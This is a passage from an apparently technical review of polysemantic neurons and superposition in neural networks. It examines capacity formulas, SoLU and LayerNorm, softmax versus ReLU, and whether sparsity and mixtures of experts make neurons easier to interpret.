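where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each of two features in opposite directions of equal length has ½, and each feature in the pentagon has 0.4. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, and the five features of the pentagon use up exactly two.

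When a network's loss is as low as possible, a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions with others. A feature gets a dimension to itself if more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than that amount when its capacity is 1. It gets no capacity if an increase from zero would reduce the loss by less than that amount.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a model that has to compute Σ_i v_i x_i² with fewer squaring neurons than features. Here v_i is the importance of feature i, and the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

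(K − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)²,

where K is the average of x_i⁴. K is 3 for a normal distribution and larger for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. Rare features therefore make accurate representation more valuable relative to the cost of interference. The best solution gives feature i part of a dimension only if

2c/(K − 1) < v_i < c,

where c is a cut-off that depends on the total capacity. No v_i can satisfy this unless K is above 3.

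If a feature is present with probability p and its strength is drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero, K is 9/(5p). Such features can share only if they are present less than 60% of the time. At p = 0.1, features with importance between 0.12c and c share. At p = 0.01, the range widens to 0.011c to c.

Scherlis and colleagues also trained small networks with quadratic, ReLU and GELU activations. The general pattern was the same for all three. When features were common, the networks switched abruptly between representing a feature and ignoring it, and when features were rare, there was partial sharing. The noise formula gives the quadratic kernel (x·k)² a ratio of 3N/d², or about 0.016 for the sizes of GPT-2 small, compared with 2 for ReLU. If the kernel's precision were the main cause of sharing, we would expect the activations to differ more clearly. But the networks had only six features,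 and the function they had to learn changed along with the activation.

Even with the same total capacity, neurons can mix different numbers of features. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, features often form small groups, such as opposite pairs, and the groups don't interfere with one another. Neurons aligned with these groups would each mix only a few features. In the quadratic model, all the partly represented features belong to one large group, so each neuron that represents them mixes many.

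### Sharing without a shortage

A neuron can also seem polysemantic when the model has enough dimensions for all its features. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a layer that multiplies two numbers x and y. A natural method is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4, then subtract the second from the first. A neuron that helps approximate the first term responds when either x or y is large, even though the problem has only two dimensions. The post also notes that a network may represent features non-linearly, or use dense codes that don't divide into features. Its writer still expects superposition to cause a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models.

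A neuron may also come to respond to unrelated concepts by chance during training. *Incidental polysemanticity* describes a toy network with at least as many neurons as features. The network reconstructs its input as ReLU(WWᵀx), and a penalty on the size of the activations leads it to represent each feature with few neurons. The penalty shrinks all non-zero weights at the same rate, while the benefit of representing a feature increases large weights faster than small ones. The neuron with the largest random starting weight for a feature therefore tends to become the one that represents it.

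In a layer with N neurons, two features have the same leading neuron with probability 1/N. F features form about F²/2 pairs, so about F²/(2N) pairs collide. In half of these collisions, the two weights have opposite signs, so the final ReLU removes the interference and both features can stay on the neuron. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about F²/(4N). With 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256, but only four out of 4,096. Experimental results over this range of widths were fairly close to the formula. This kind of sharing becomes rare only when N approaches F², so having as many neurons as features isn't enough to remove it.

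In this experiment, no input contained two features, so sharing a neuron did no harm. A reader commenting on *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that sharing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features rarely do. The result also depends on the penalty, which is not common in practice. However, Lecomte et al. found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, the published version of the work, that noise in the neurons can cause accidental sharing too. The hidden units also have no ReLU, so they can separate two features by sign, which ordinary feed-forward neurons cannot do. The count F²/(4N) therefore doesn't apply directly to a language model.

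### Computing with overlapping features

A feed-forward layer also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. For example, it might combine "France" and "capital" to produce "Paris". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies how many such logical operations a network can carry out when its inputs and outputs are both in superposition. In the paper's main example, each output feature is the AND of two input features, so it is active when both are.

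Their upper limit comes from a counting argument. A network needs different weights for each list of M such operations, and specifying one list takes on the order of M log M bits. A layer with n inputs and n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, M can't be larger than about n²/log n. This limit holds even if the network is allowed some errors. If we ignore the unknown constant, a layer with 3,072 inputs and 3,072 neurons could compute at most about 500,000 features, or roughly 160 per neuron. If the layer only has to represent features, without computing anything, the number of features can grow exponentially with n.

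Adler and Shavit also constructed ReLU networks that come close to the limit when only a few input features are active at once. These networks need about √M log M neurons and make no errors, so heavy sharing can be compatible with exact computation. The upper limit does not depend on the activation function, so a less precise kernel can't raise it. The kernel could still affect how easily training approaches the limit.

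The noise in these computations depends mainly on how many features are active, whereas the noise formula counts every stored pair. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) considered a vector of width d that is the sum of k active features out of m possible ones, each with a random direction. A unit that detects one feature in this vector has interference of about √(k/d). Inactive features add nothing to the vector, so m matters only because more possible features mean more chances of a false alarm.

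A unit that looks for two features together adds its matches with both. Without interference the total is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of them are present, so the unit should respond only above a threshold between 1 and 2. Li and colleagues calculated the width at which all possible pairs of features give the right answer. With the threshold at 1.5, the width is

4k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log m))²

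when m is much larger than k. With the best threshold, it falls to

k(3√(2 log k) + √(2 log m))².

For a million possible features with ten active, these formulas give about 2,200 and 1,400 dimensions, although they are exact only as k and m grow. The best threshold is about 1.63, which is above the midpoint because pairs with one feature present vastly outnumber pairs with both, so there are many more chances for false alarms. Using this threshold instead of the midpoint reduces the width by a factor of about 1.6. The factor approaches four only when log k is negligible next to log m, and k being small relative to m is not enough. Changing only the bias can therefore let a layer support more superposition. But each of the half a trillion pairs needs its own unit to read the vector, so these widths don't measure how many features a layer of 1,400 neurons can compute.

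### How harmful is interference in a trained model?

If a model benefits from superposition, it should tolerate interference that does little damage. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 1,024 ReLU neurons and vectors of width 256. They replaced the feed-forward layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then calculated how strongly tokens, positions and features directly affect one another and the next-word scores. This turned the model's 2.9 million weights into about 331 million "virtual weights". These connections all pass through the same 256 dimensions, so training can't set them independently.

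The largest direct effect of the token "IN" on the next-word scores was to promote "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This effect can therefore only make predictions worse. The ReLU kernel can't be the cause, because the direct connection bypasses the feed-forward layer. A more likely cause is that the model has to fit 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions.

Turner and colleagues measured how much each virtual weight influenced the model's predictions and, for a sample of weights, whether removing the weight made the predictions better or worse. The most influential weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and in each family of weights their benefit was at least ten times the damage from any harmful one. Removing the 70% of weights with the least influence raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error), from a training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85% raised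 it by 0.07. In a random sample of weights, about 48% were helpful on average and 13% had no effect. The rest were harmful on average, though often by too little to be sure.

Training therefore seems to leave many harmful connections in place while keeping their influence small. This supports the assumption that a model can work despite noisy recall. It also suggests that the total noise in a vector can be a poor measure of the harm, because much of the noise may point towards words that have no chance of coming next. However, the model is tiny, and some of the transcoder's features are themselves polysemantic.

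### What would change the amount of sharing?

The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict that different factors increase or reduce sharing. In the table, the imprecise-kernel row uses the noise formula to measure precision.

| Explanation | More neurons, same input width | Rarer features | Sharper activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise kernel | More sharing, because N/(2d) rises | No effect | Less sharing |
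| Superposition | Less sharing once neurons are no longer scarce | More sharing | Depends on how well it filters interference |
| Accidental sharing | Fewer shared neurons, in proportion to 1/N | More sharing, because collisions cost less | No clear prediction |
| Computation in superposition | More features in total, about as many per neuron | More sharing | Same upper limit |

The effect of feature frequency is the best evidence for superposition. When Elhage and colleagues and Scherlis and colleagues made features rarer while keeping the activation function fixed, sharing appeared. The noise formula has no term for how often a feature occurs, so it can't account for this result. This evidence comes from toy models, but researchers could run a similar test on a small language model by changing how often certain topics or phrases appear in its training text.

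Adding neurons is a less decisive test of whether a shortage of neurons causes polysemanticity. Even if it does, a larger layer might represent additional rare features, and its neurons could then stay as polysemantic as before. The number of features per neuron would fall only once the layer had few useful features left to add.

Evidence on the activation function is mixed. The choice of function made little difference to the general pattern in the toy networks of Scherlis and colleagues. According to a summary in *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Hollard and colleagues (2025) found that superlinear activation functions, which grow faster than their input, worsened interference in vision networks with fewer than 1.5 million parameters. A superlinear function such as squared ReLU should reduce interference according to the noise formula, but Hollard and colleagues looked at overlap between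 features rather than retrieval noise.

### Other differences between attention and feed-forward layers

Zhong and colleagues compare the usual designs of the two layers in a table:

| Component | Attention | Feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Exponential | ReLU or SiLU |
| Normalisation | Yes | None |
| Multiple heads | Yes | None |
| Sparsity | None | Mixture of experts |
| Gating | None | SwiGLU |

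A mixture of experts divides the neurons into blocks and uses only some of them for each input. SwiGLU is a common form of gating. Zhong and colleagues point out that either layer could, in principle, use any of these components.

They offer the difference in kernels, but none of the other rows, as an explanation of polysemantic neurons. They justify sparsity by arguing that only a few keys in a large memory are relevant to any one query, and they leave open why gating works. None of these arguments implies that a sparse or gated layer would have neurons with fewer meanings.

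Heads could even have the opposite effect. Zhong and colleagues recommend revisiting feed-forward layers with several heads, and suggest that heads might "enhance superposition to improve knowledge capacity". If they are right, such a layer could store more knowledge but have neurons that are harder to interpret.

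## Does a sharper activation function give cleaner neurons?

Zhong and colleagues cite one experiment to support their conjecture. For *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained language models at Anthropic with a sharper activation function called SoLU. People who inspected the neurons found more of them easy to interpret, but SoLU appeared to hide some features instead of removing them. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in these interpretability ratings as a way to compare designs.

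### How SoLU works

GELU is approximately z multiplied by the sigmoid of 1.7z, where the sigmoid is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with the softmax from attention. If z is now the list of all N matches in a layer, then

SoLU(z) = z · softmax(z),

which multiplies each match by its own softmax weight. The weights add up to 1, so a strong match reduces the output of every other neuron.

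For the matches (4, 1, 4, 1), the softmax weights are about 0.48, 0.02, 0.48 and 0.02, and the output is roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so the weak matches almost disappear. For (1, 1, 1, 1), every weight is ¼, so the output is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU keeps about 95% of the first one's length and only a quarter of the second's. SoLU therefore shrinks a pattern spread over several neurons much more than a pattern confined to one.

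This favours lining features up with single neurons during training. But although SoLU penalises features that need several neurons at once, it doesn't penalise a neuron for responding to several features. For example, if one neuron has a match of 4 with each of two unrelated concepts, and the other three neurons have a match of 0 with both, that neuron's output after SoLU is about 3.8 for either concept.

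### The calculated noise

To treat SoLU as a kernel, Zhong and colleagues leave out the softmax's denominator, as they did for attention, and add a temperature τ:

κ(x, k) = (x·k) exp(x·k/τ).

For a normal variable X with mean zero and variance d, the mean of X² exp(aX) is (d + a²d²) exp(a²d/2). With a = 2/τ, the mean squared mismatch is

d(1 + 4d/τ²) exp(2d/τ²),

and the squared score of the right key is d² exp(2d/τ). The inverse signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

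(N/d)(1 + 4d/τ²) exp(2d/τ² − 2d/τ).

At τ = √d, this becomes 5N/d times exp(2 − 2√d). Zhong and colleagues omit the 2 in the exponent and give 5N/(d exp(2√d)), which is too low by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The error makes no practical difference, because for a layer the size of GPT-2 small's, even the full formula gives only about 10⁻²², compared with 2 for ReLU.

Temperature matters much more. The trained SoLU models had no τ, so their sharpness depended on how large the matches became in training. If the match with the right key is 4, as in the worked vectors, the same formula gives about 0.0015. If that match is 1, it gives 0.55, only about four times better than ReLU. SoLU is more precise than ReLU in all these cases, but 10⁻²² is not a reliable estimate for a real SoLU layer.

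### Rating the neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with SoLU and one without, ranging from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Some of the researchers rated 60 random neurons from each model at five of these sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at about 20 text snippets that strongly activated it, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

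In the models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 33% without SoLU and 42% with it. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. Chance could also explain some of the difference between the models. With samples this small, the true effect in the largest model could be anywhere from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 26. The gain of about 25 points in the four smaller models is much more certain, because together they provide 240 neurons with SoLU and 240 without.

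The gain was especially noticeable in early layers, where the team had previously made almost no progress. For example, it found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, one neuron seemed to respond only to text in base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. Its output weights made similar strings more likely and common English words less likely, so it fits the key-value description well. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), a later project on describing neurons automatically, used a six-layer SoLU model for this reason, but did not compare it with a model that used another activation function.

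### How LayerNorm brings suppressed features back

SoLU on its own made the models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the effect was worse in larger models. Elhage and colleagues solved this by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. With LayerNorm added, each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size.

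The same step can undo SoLU's suppression. Consider a layer of eight neurons and two possible lists of matches:

| Matches | Length after SoLU | Length after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3.55 | 2.83 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.37 | 2.83 |

SoLU makes the spread-out pattern almost ten times shorter than the single-neuron pattern, but LayerNorm, before its learned scale and offset, gives both the same length, so the rest of the model can use either one as easily. If both patterns occur together on different neurons, LayerNorm rescales them by the same factor, and the strong neuron still dominates. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that their models have two tiers of features. Some line up with neurons and produce large activations, while others are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is present.

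One researcher checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, by sorting about 1,000 examples, taken before and after LayerNorm, by whether they fitted this pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The difference was striking, although the check was informal and the researcher knew which group each example came from.

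The raters judged the activations before LayerNorm, but the rest of the model uses them after it. SoLU also makes weak matches harder for raters to see. On the same input, a match of 1 produces an activation about 80 times smaller than a match of 4, instead of four times smaller. The snippets showed stronger activations in a darker shade, so raters could easily miss weak responses to unrelated concepts.

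Part of the improvement in the ratings may also come from recording the activations after dividing by the softmax's denominator. The extra LayerNorm cancels this division, so the division doesn't affect what the model computes. But it lowers a neuron's recorded activation whenever other neurons are strongly active, and this can change which texts rank highest for that neuron.

LayerNorm may explain another part of the gain. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. LayerNorm does not sharpen the kernel, so a sharper kernel can't explain the whole gain, although this comparison covered only 60 neurons per model.

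In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that a neuron's top examples show only whether it has a single meaning when strongly active. They had hoped that neurons with a single meaning at strong activations would usually keep it at weaker ones, but further experiments made them less optimistic, especially about designs meant to make strong activations cleaner. They now consider judging neurons by their top examples "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments".

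### Replacing ReLU with softmax

Elhage and colleagues took LayerNorm's effect on performance as evidence for superposition, because the models recovered once they could use spread-out features again. But LayerNorm also corrects the size of the activations, which is why it was originally added. A study of translation models suggests that size alone can matter a lot.

Shen, Guo and colleagues replaced ReLU in the feed-forward layers with softmax in *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer* (2023). They trained each version to translate from German to English and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. They also compared the variance of the layer's output with the variance of the vector the model adds it to.

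| Version of the layer | Output variance divided by incoming variance | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.27 | 34.22 |
| Softmax alone | 0.01 | 33.08 |
| Softmax with an extra LayerNorm | 0.34 | 34.21 |

With softmax alone, the layer's output was so small that it hardly changed the incoming vector. Applying LayerNorm to the layer's output, instead of its activations, restored both the size and the score. SoLU without LayerNorm also produces small activations when many neurons have similar matches, so its poor performance may have the same cause. The kernel's precision is unlikely to explain either result, because LayerNorm, apart from subtracting the average, rescales the wanted and unwanted parts together and leaves their ratio unchanged.

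Shen and colleagues varied the number of neurons from 32 to 4,096. ReLU beat plain softmax at every size. Softmax with LayerNorm was about as good as ReLU in smaller layers but fell behind at 3,072 and 4,096 neurons. More than 85% of the total softmax weight went to the top 0.2% of neurons, which is about six neurons in a layer of 3,072. Raising the temperature to spread the weights out had little effect.

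This result fits one part of the conjecture, since a large feed-forward memory seems to benefit from a function that uses many neurons at once. But Shen and colleagues attribute the result to how the layer trains. Neurons with tiny softmax weights receive little gradient, so training hardly improves them. The neurons' values also ended up similar, which leaves less room for different information. The study did not examine what individual neurons respond to, so it doesn't show that the ReLU layers did better because they stored unrelated facts in the same neurons.

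The conjecture also holds that attention needs a precise kernel, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Shen and colleagues put ReLU into attention, training failed to converge because the variance of the output grows with the length of the text. Scaling the output by text length let the model train, but it scored 33.19 instead of 34.22. With further changes to the training loss, a transformer that used ReLU in both kinds of layer translated long documents better than the ordinary one.

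Wortsman, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, found that ReLU divided by the number of positions approached or matched softmax in models that classify images. With this scaling, none of the activation functions they tested, including squared ReLU and GELU, was clearly best. Attention in these models seems to depend more on the scale of its output than on how sharp the kernel is. But classifying an image may require less exact retrieval than finding a particular word in a text.

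### Does SoLU trade knowledge for precision?

Zhong and colleagues say that SoLU made neurons markedly more monosemantic but reduced accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. They conclude that the kernel controls a trade-off between how much a model stores and how precisely it retrieves what it has stored.

The original results give much less support to this conclusion. Elhage and colleagues tested their models on TriviaQA, arithmetic and five other benchmarks. The ordinary models did better on TriviaQA, but the SoLU models did better on arithmetic. Results were similar on most of the other tests, including MMLU, whose exam questions also require a lot of factual knowledge. Overall, they report "no systematic trend one way or the other".

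A loss on TriviaQA together with a gain in arithmetic could reflect a trade of knowledge for precision. But these are only two of seven results, and the experiment was not designed to separate stored facts from other abilities. The tested models also had the extra LayerNorm, which may have brought back the spread-out features, so it is unclear whether the comparison is between a monosemantic memory and a polysemantic one.

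The SoLU results are at most a weak hint that sharper functions make models worse at recalling facts. The models without LayerNorm had a larger loss overall, but the researchers didn't show that they forgot facts in particular, and the small activations could also explain the loss. The noise formula doesn't predict a trade-off between sharpness and recall either.

Other studies also conflict on whether monosemantic neurons help or hurt performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the question as unsettled. It cites Wang et al. for the finding that reducing monosemanticity improves performance, and Yan et al. for a positive correlation between monosemanticity and a model's capacity.

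### The limit of one active neuron

If we make softmax as sharp as possible, only the neuron with the strongest match stays active. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that training models with this restriction eliminated superposition, because a feature could no longer be spread over several neurons. But individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

They attribute this to the way language models learn, which is by assigning probabilities to the next token. Suppose a text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each determines a different next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability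 evenly between two tokens. Its loss is then ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is lower even though this polysemantic neuron never determines exactly which feature is present.

SoLU does not address this case, in which one neuron responds strongly to each of two concepts. Anthropic's researchers concluded that architectural changes could not produce fully monosemantic language models. The result also counts against the conjecture, because neurons still have several meanings here even though the selection of neurons is as sharp as possible.

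### Cleaner neurons with the same function

The amount of polysemanticity can also change while the activation function stays the same. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions and trained networks with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. Each feature was present in one of every 64 inputs on average. To test the neurons, they presented the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

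Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss, but some were mostly polysemantic and others mostly monosemantic. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The results for GELU were similar. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results.

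The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. When Jermyn and colleagues started training with biases around −1, the networks reliably became highly monosemantic. A negative bias also makes retrieval more precise, so precision and monosemanticity went together in these networks, as the conjecture would suggest. But the networks had twice as many neurons as features, so each feature could have its own neuron. In a language model with more features than neurons, negative biases alone could not give every feature its own neuron.

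### The missing test with squared ReLU

Squared ReLU would be a better test of the conjecture than SoLU. It acts on each neuron separately, without SoLU's shared denominator, and its calculated noise is far lower than ReLU's. Researchers could train two language models that differ only in using ReLU or squared ReLU, then compare what their neurons respond to. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

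OpenAI reported in 2023 that training models with different activation functions improved the scores of GPT-4's explanations of the models' neurons. According to the research credits, one of these was a "sparse activation function". The announcement includes no figures for the improvement, and a better explanation score doesn't show that a neuron has fewer meanings.

The closest direct test is still the set of digit classifiers that Krotov and Hopfield trained in 2016, which included both ReLU and squared ReLU. For 2,000 hidden units and 784-pixel images, the noise formula gives a ratio of about 1.3 with ReLU and 0.005 with squared ReLU, though these values are only a rough guide because real images are not random vectors. Despite this large difference, with both functions the keys were fragments of digits. Whole digits dominated only at the 29th power of the match.

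A follow-up paper, *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017), describes even the learned prototypes as constructed representations, not copies of single training images. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026), a review of such networks, treats the shift from fragments to prototypes as a change in how the networks compute, not only in how much they can store. It also warns that although these memories resist deliberately misleading inputs, other networks with similarly sharp activation functions may not. Their specialised units may not carry over to other networks either, since the classifiers had a single hidden layer and only ten classes to distinguish.

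## Does sparsity give cleaner neurons?

A sharper activation function shrinks weak matches, while sparsity completely removes some matches or the weights behind them. Three designs are called sparse. In a layer with sparse activations, only a few neurons are active on each input. In a mixture of experts, the neurons are divided into blocks called experts, and a router switches on only some of the experts for each input. In a weight-sparse model, most individual weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections.

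All three can reduce interference, but it is less clear that they leave neurons with fewer meanings. In several experiments, whole experts, combinations of neurons or single weights became easy to interpret, rather than individual neurons.

### Few active neurons

Without a bias, a ReLU neuron with a random key is active on half of random inputs. Trained neurons are usually active much less often. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) documented this at every depth in language and vision transformers of many sizes. Models with more layers and wider feed-forward layers had a smaller share of active neurons.

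In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, the share of active neurons was as low as 10% in some layers. If a negative bias causes this, the noise formula gives a ratio of about 0.17, instead of 2, for a layer the size of those in GPT-2 small. A layer without biases could get a similar result if its keys pointed away from a direction that all its inputs share.

But sparse activations don't prove that each neuron represents a single concept. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* also reports sparsity in networks trained on random labels or random inputs, where there are no concepts to separate.

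Researchers can impose more sparsity with top-k selection, which keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. With a small k, transformers became less sensitive to noisy training data and corrupted inputs, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied how sparsity affects interpretability, using small language models trained on records of chess games. Chess is convenient because each board position has known properties that a neuron might represent. For each property, they found the neuron that predicts it best and recorded its F1 score, which is high only if the neuron is active on most positions with the property and on few others. They call the average of these scores over all properties the coverage.

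Replacing GELU with ReLU or top-k selection usually raised coverage, especially in larger models, but the sparsest settings were not always the best. In the main comparison of designs, ReLU had lower coverage than GELU (0.312 against 0.356). Width had a clearer effect. A layer with 8,192 neurons reached 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a sparse autoencoder trained on a narrower model, at a similar total number of parameters. But a wider layer also has more neurons from which to pick the best, which raises coverage even if the average neuron is no cleaner.

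With top-k selection, a neuron with the key a + b would still respond to both of the unrelated concepts a and b, as it would with a sharper kernel. Top-k selection mainly removes weak responses, which fits the earlier finding by Ye, Suzuki and colleagues that neurons were easier to explain from their ten largest activations per token.

### How routing changes the noise formula

Zhong and colleagues write a feed-forward layer with experts as

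FFN(x) = Σ_e g_e(x) Σ_{i in e} v_i ReLU(k_i·x),

where g_e(x) is the router's weight for expert e. A typical router multiplies the input by one vector per expert, keeps the highest one or few scores, and turns them into weights with softmax. Every other expert gets a weight of zero, so the model doesn't have to compute it. The kernel score of a neuron is now g_e(x) · max(0, k_i·x), which means that even a strong match has no effect if the neuron's expert is off.

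Suppose a layer divides its N neurons equally among E experts, and the router always picks the expert that holds the wanted pair. Only N/E neurons can then interfere, so the ratio for ReLU falls from N/(2d) to N/(2dE). With d = 768, eight experts of 3,072 neurons each store 24,576 pairs. The ratio is 16 if all eight experts are active, but 2 if only the right one is active. The layer stores eight times as many pairs as a single 3,072-neuron block, with the same noise and almost the same amount of computation.

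If the router picks a wrong expert, the wanted value is missing and the output is pure noise. This is hard to detect from the output's length, because it is only about 18% shorter than a correct output. By a rough estimate, with all eight experts active, the right value would still have the highest score for 98% of the keys. A router that is wrong more than about 2% of the time would therefore cause more errors than it prevents, although it would still avoid seven eighths of the computation.

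Using two experts at once makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but adds noise. If the right expert has weight g and a wrong one has weight 1 − g, the ratio in this example is 2 + 2(1 − g)²/g². That gives 4 for equal weights, 2.4 if the right expert has weight 0.7, and 13 if it has weight 0.3.

Routing can also change what a neuron responds to, which the noise formula doesn't cover. If the router sends inputs with a to the expert containing the neuron with the key a + b, and inputs with b to another expert, the neuron only acts on a. Routing also makes features more common within an expert. If a feature occurs in 1% of all inputs, and the router sends all of these to one of eight experts that receive equal shares of the inputs, the feature occurs in 8% of that expert's inputs. This reduces the benefit of having the feature share neurons, although 8% is still far below the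 57% limit in the earlier example with one hidden unit.

### Superposition in a toy mixture

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, added experts to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, so that each expert compresses and reconstructs the features separately. In one experiment, each network had 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, either in a single block or split equally among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts a network had, the fewer features it represented per dimension. The single block represented more features than it had dimensions, while the mixtures tended to stop at about one feature per dimension.

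Superposition fell in these networks partly because the mixtures left features out. The single block reconstructed its inputs more accurately, though mixtures with many experts came close. Adding experts also made the abrupt switch between sharing a dimension and dropping a feature more gradual.

Chaudhari and colleagues call features monosemantic if they overlap little, whether or not they line up with neurons. Two perpendicular features, each at 45° to the axes of two neurons, would count as monosemantic in this sense because they don't overlap, but both neurons respond to both features.

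### Experts designed for interpretability

A mixture of experts is equivalent to one very wide layer in which most neurons are inactive. Yang and colleagues designed a version called MoE-X to make this layer even sparser. Its experts use ReLU, and its router gives priority to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

To avoid running every expert, the router treats an expert's keys as random draws from a normal distribution with the same means and variances as the real keys. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of their matches with an input take little computation. The expected share of active neurons is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a μ/σ of −1 means about 325 active neurons, and a μ/σ of 0 means 1,024. The router has no weights of its own, so training it also pushes the keys towards sparser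 activations.

This is an odd way to choose an expert in a memory, because the expert with the fewest matches may not hold the right pair. The chess results suggest that the choice of router made little difference. The reconstruction score in the table measures how well one can recover the whole board from the neurons.

| Layer | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
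| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary router, ReLU experts | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |

All the models used the same number of parameters per token and predicted chess moves about equally well. Ordinary experts account for nearly all of the gain in coverage, and ReLU accounts for most of the further gain in reconstruction. But the ordinary and MoE-X mixtures each had eight experts of 2,048 neurons, with two experts active at a time, so they had four times as many neurons in total as the dense layers. This extra width could explain part of their higher scores.

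Monet and PEER have far more experts, each far smaller, and each PEER expert is a single neuron. Park et al. designed Monet to have monosemantic experts, so that researchers could edit a model's abilities by switching experts on or off. But both designs scored lower than the dense GELU layer. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because both designs choose experts by combining scores from short lists, which makes the experts' scores depend on one another.

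MoE-X was also trained on ordinary web text. The small version had a perplexity of 19.4 on one test set, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 small and 18.4 for a model with ordinary experts. A language model's explanations of 1,000 randomly selected neurons predicted their activations about as well as explanations of sparse autoencoder features did for GPT-2. Explanations of neurons in a medium-sized MoE-X did better than those for GPT-2's features. MoE-X therefore seems to make the neurons themselves easier to describe, while predicting text only slightly worse than a model with ordinary experts.

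### Expert neurons and dense neurons

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 12 published language models. It uses the probes of Gurnee and colleagues to look for 58 concepts, from parts of speech to LaTeX and computer code. For each concept, it reports the best result from any layer and, in mixtures, any expert. Single-neuron probes were often almost perfect in the mixtures but did much worse in dense models. The gap was smaller for probes that used more neurons.

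Total size alone doesn't seem to explain this result. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, scored higher than the dense model OLMo-7B. Single neurons also scored higher in models that activate a smaller share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6%, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which activates 25%.

But the method favours mixtures. They have many more experts than a dense model has layers, so taking the best result gives them more chances. Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. In an expert that receives only code, a neuron that responds to closing brackets and Korean text would look like a clean bracket neuron. This is partly reasonable, because the neuron never acts on Korean text in practice, but it means that the router separates the two concepts rather than the neuron's key.

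Filtering the tokens can also leave unequal numbers of examples with and without the concept. If 90% of the tokens sent to an expert have the concept, a probe that always predicts it gets an F1 score of 0.95. Like the earlier probes, these probes also provide little evidence about the average neuron.

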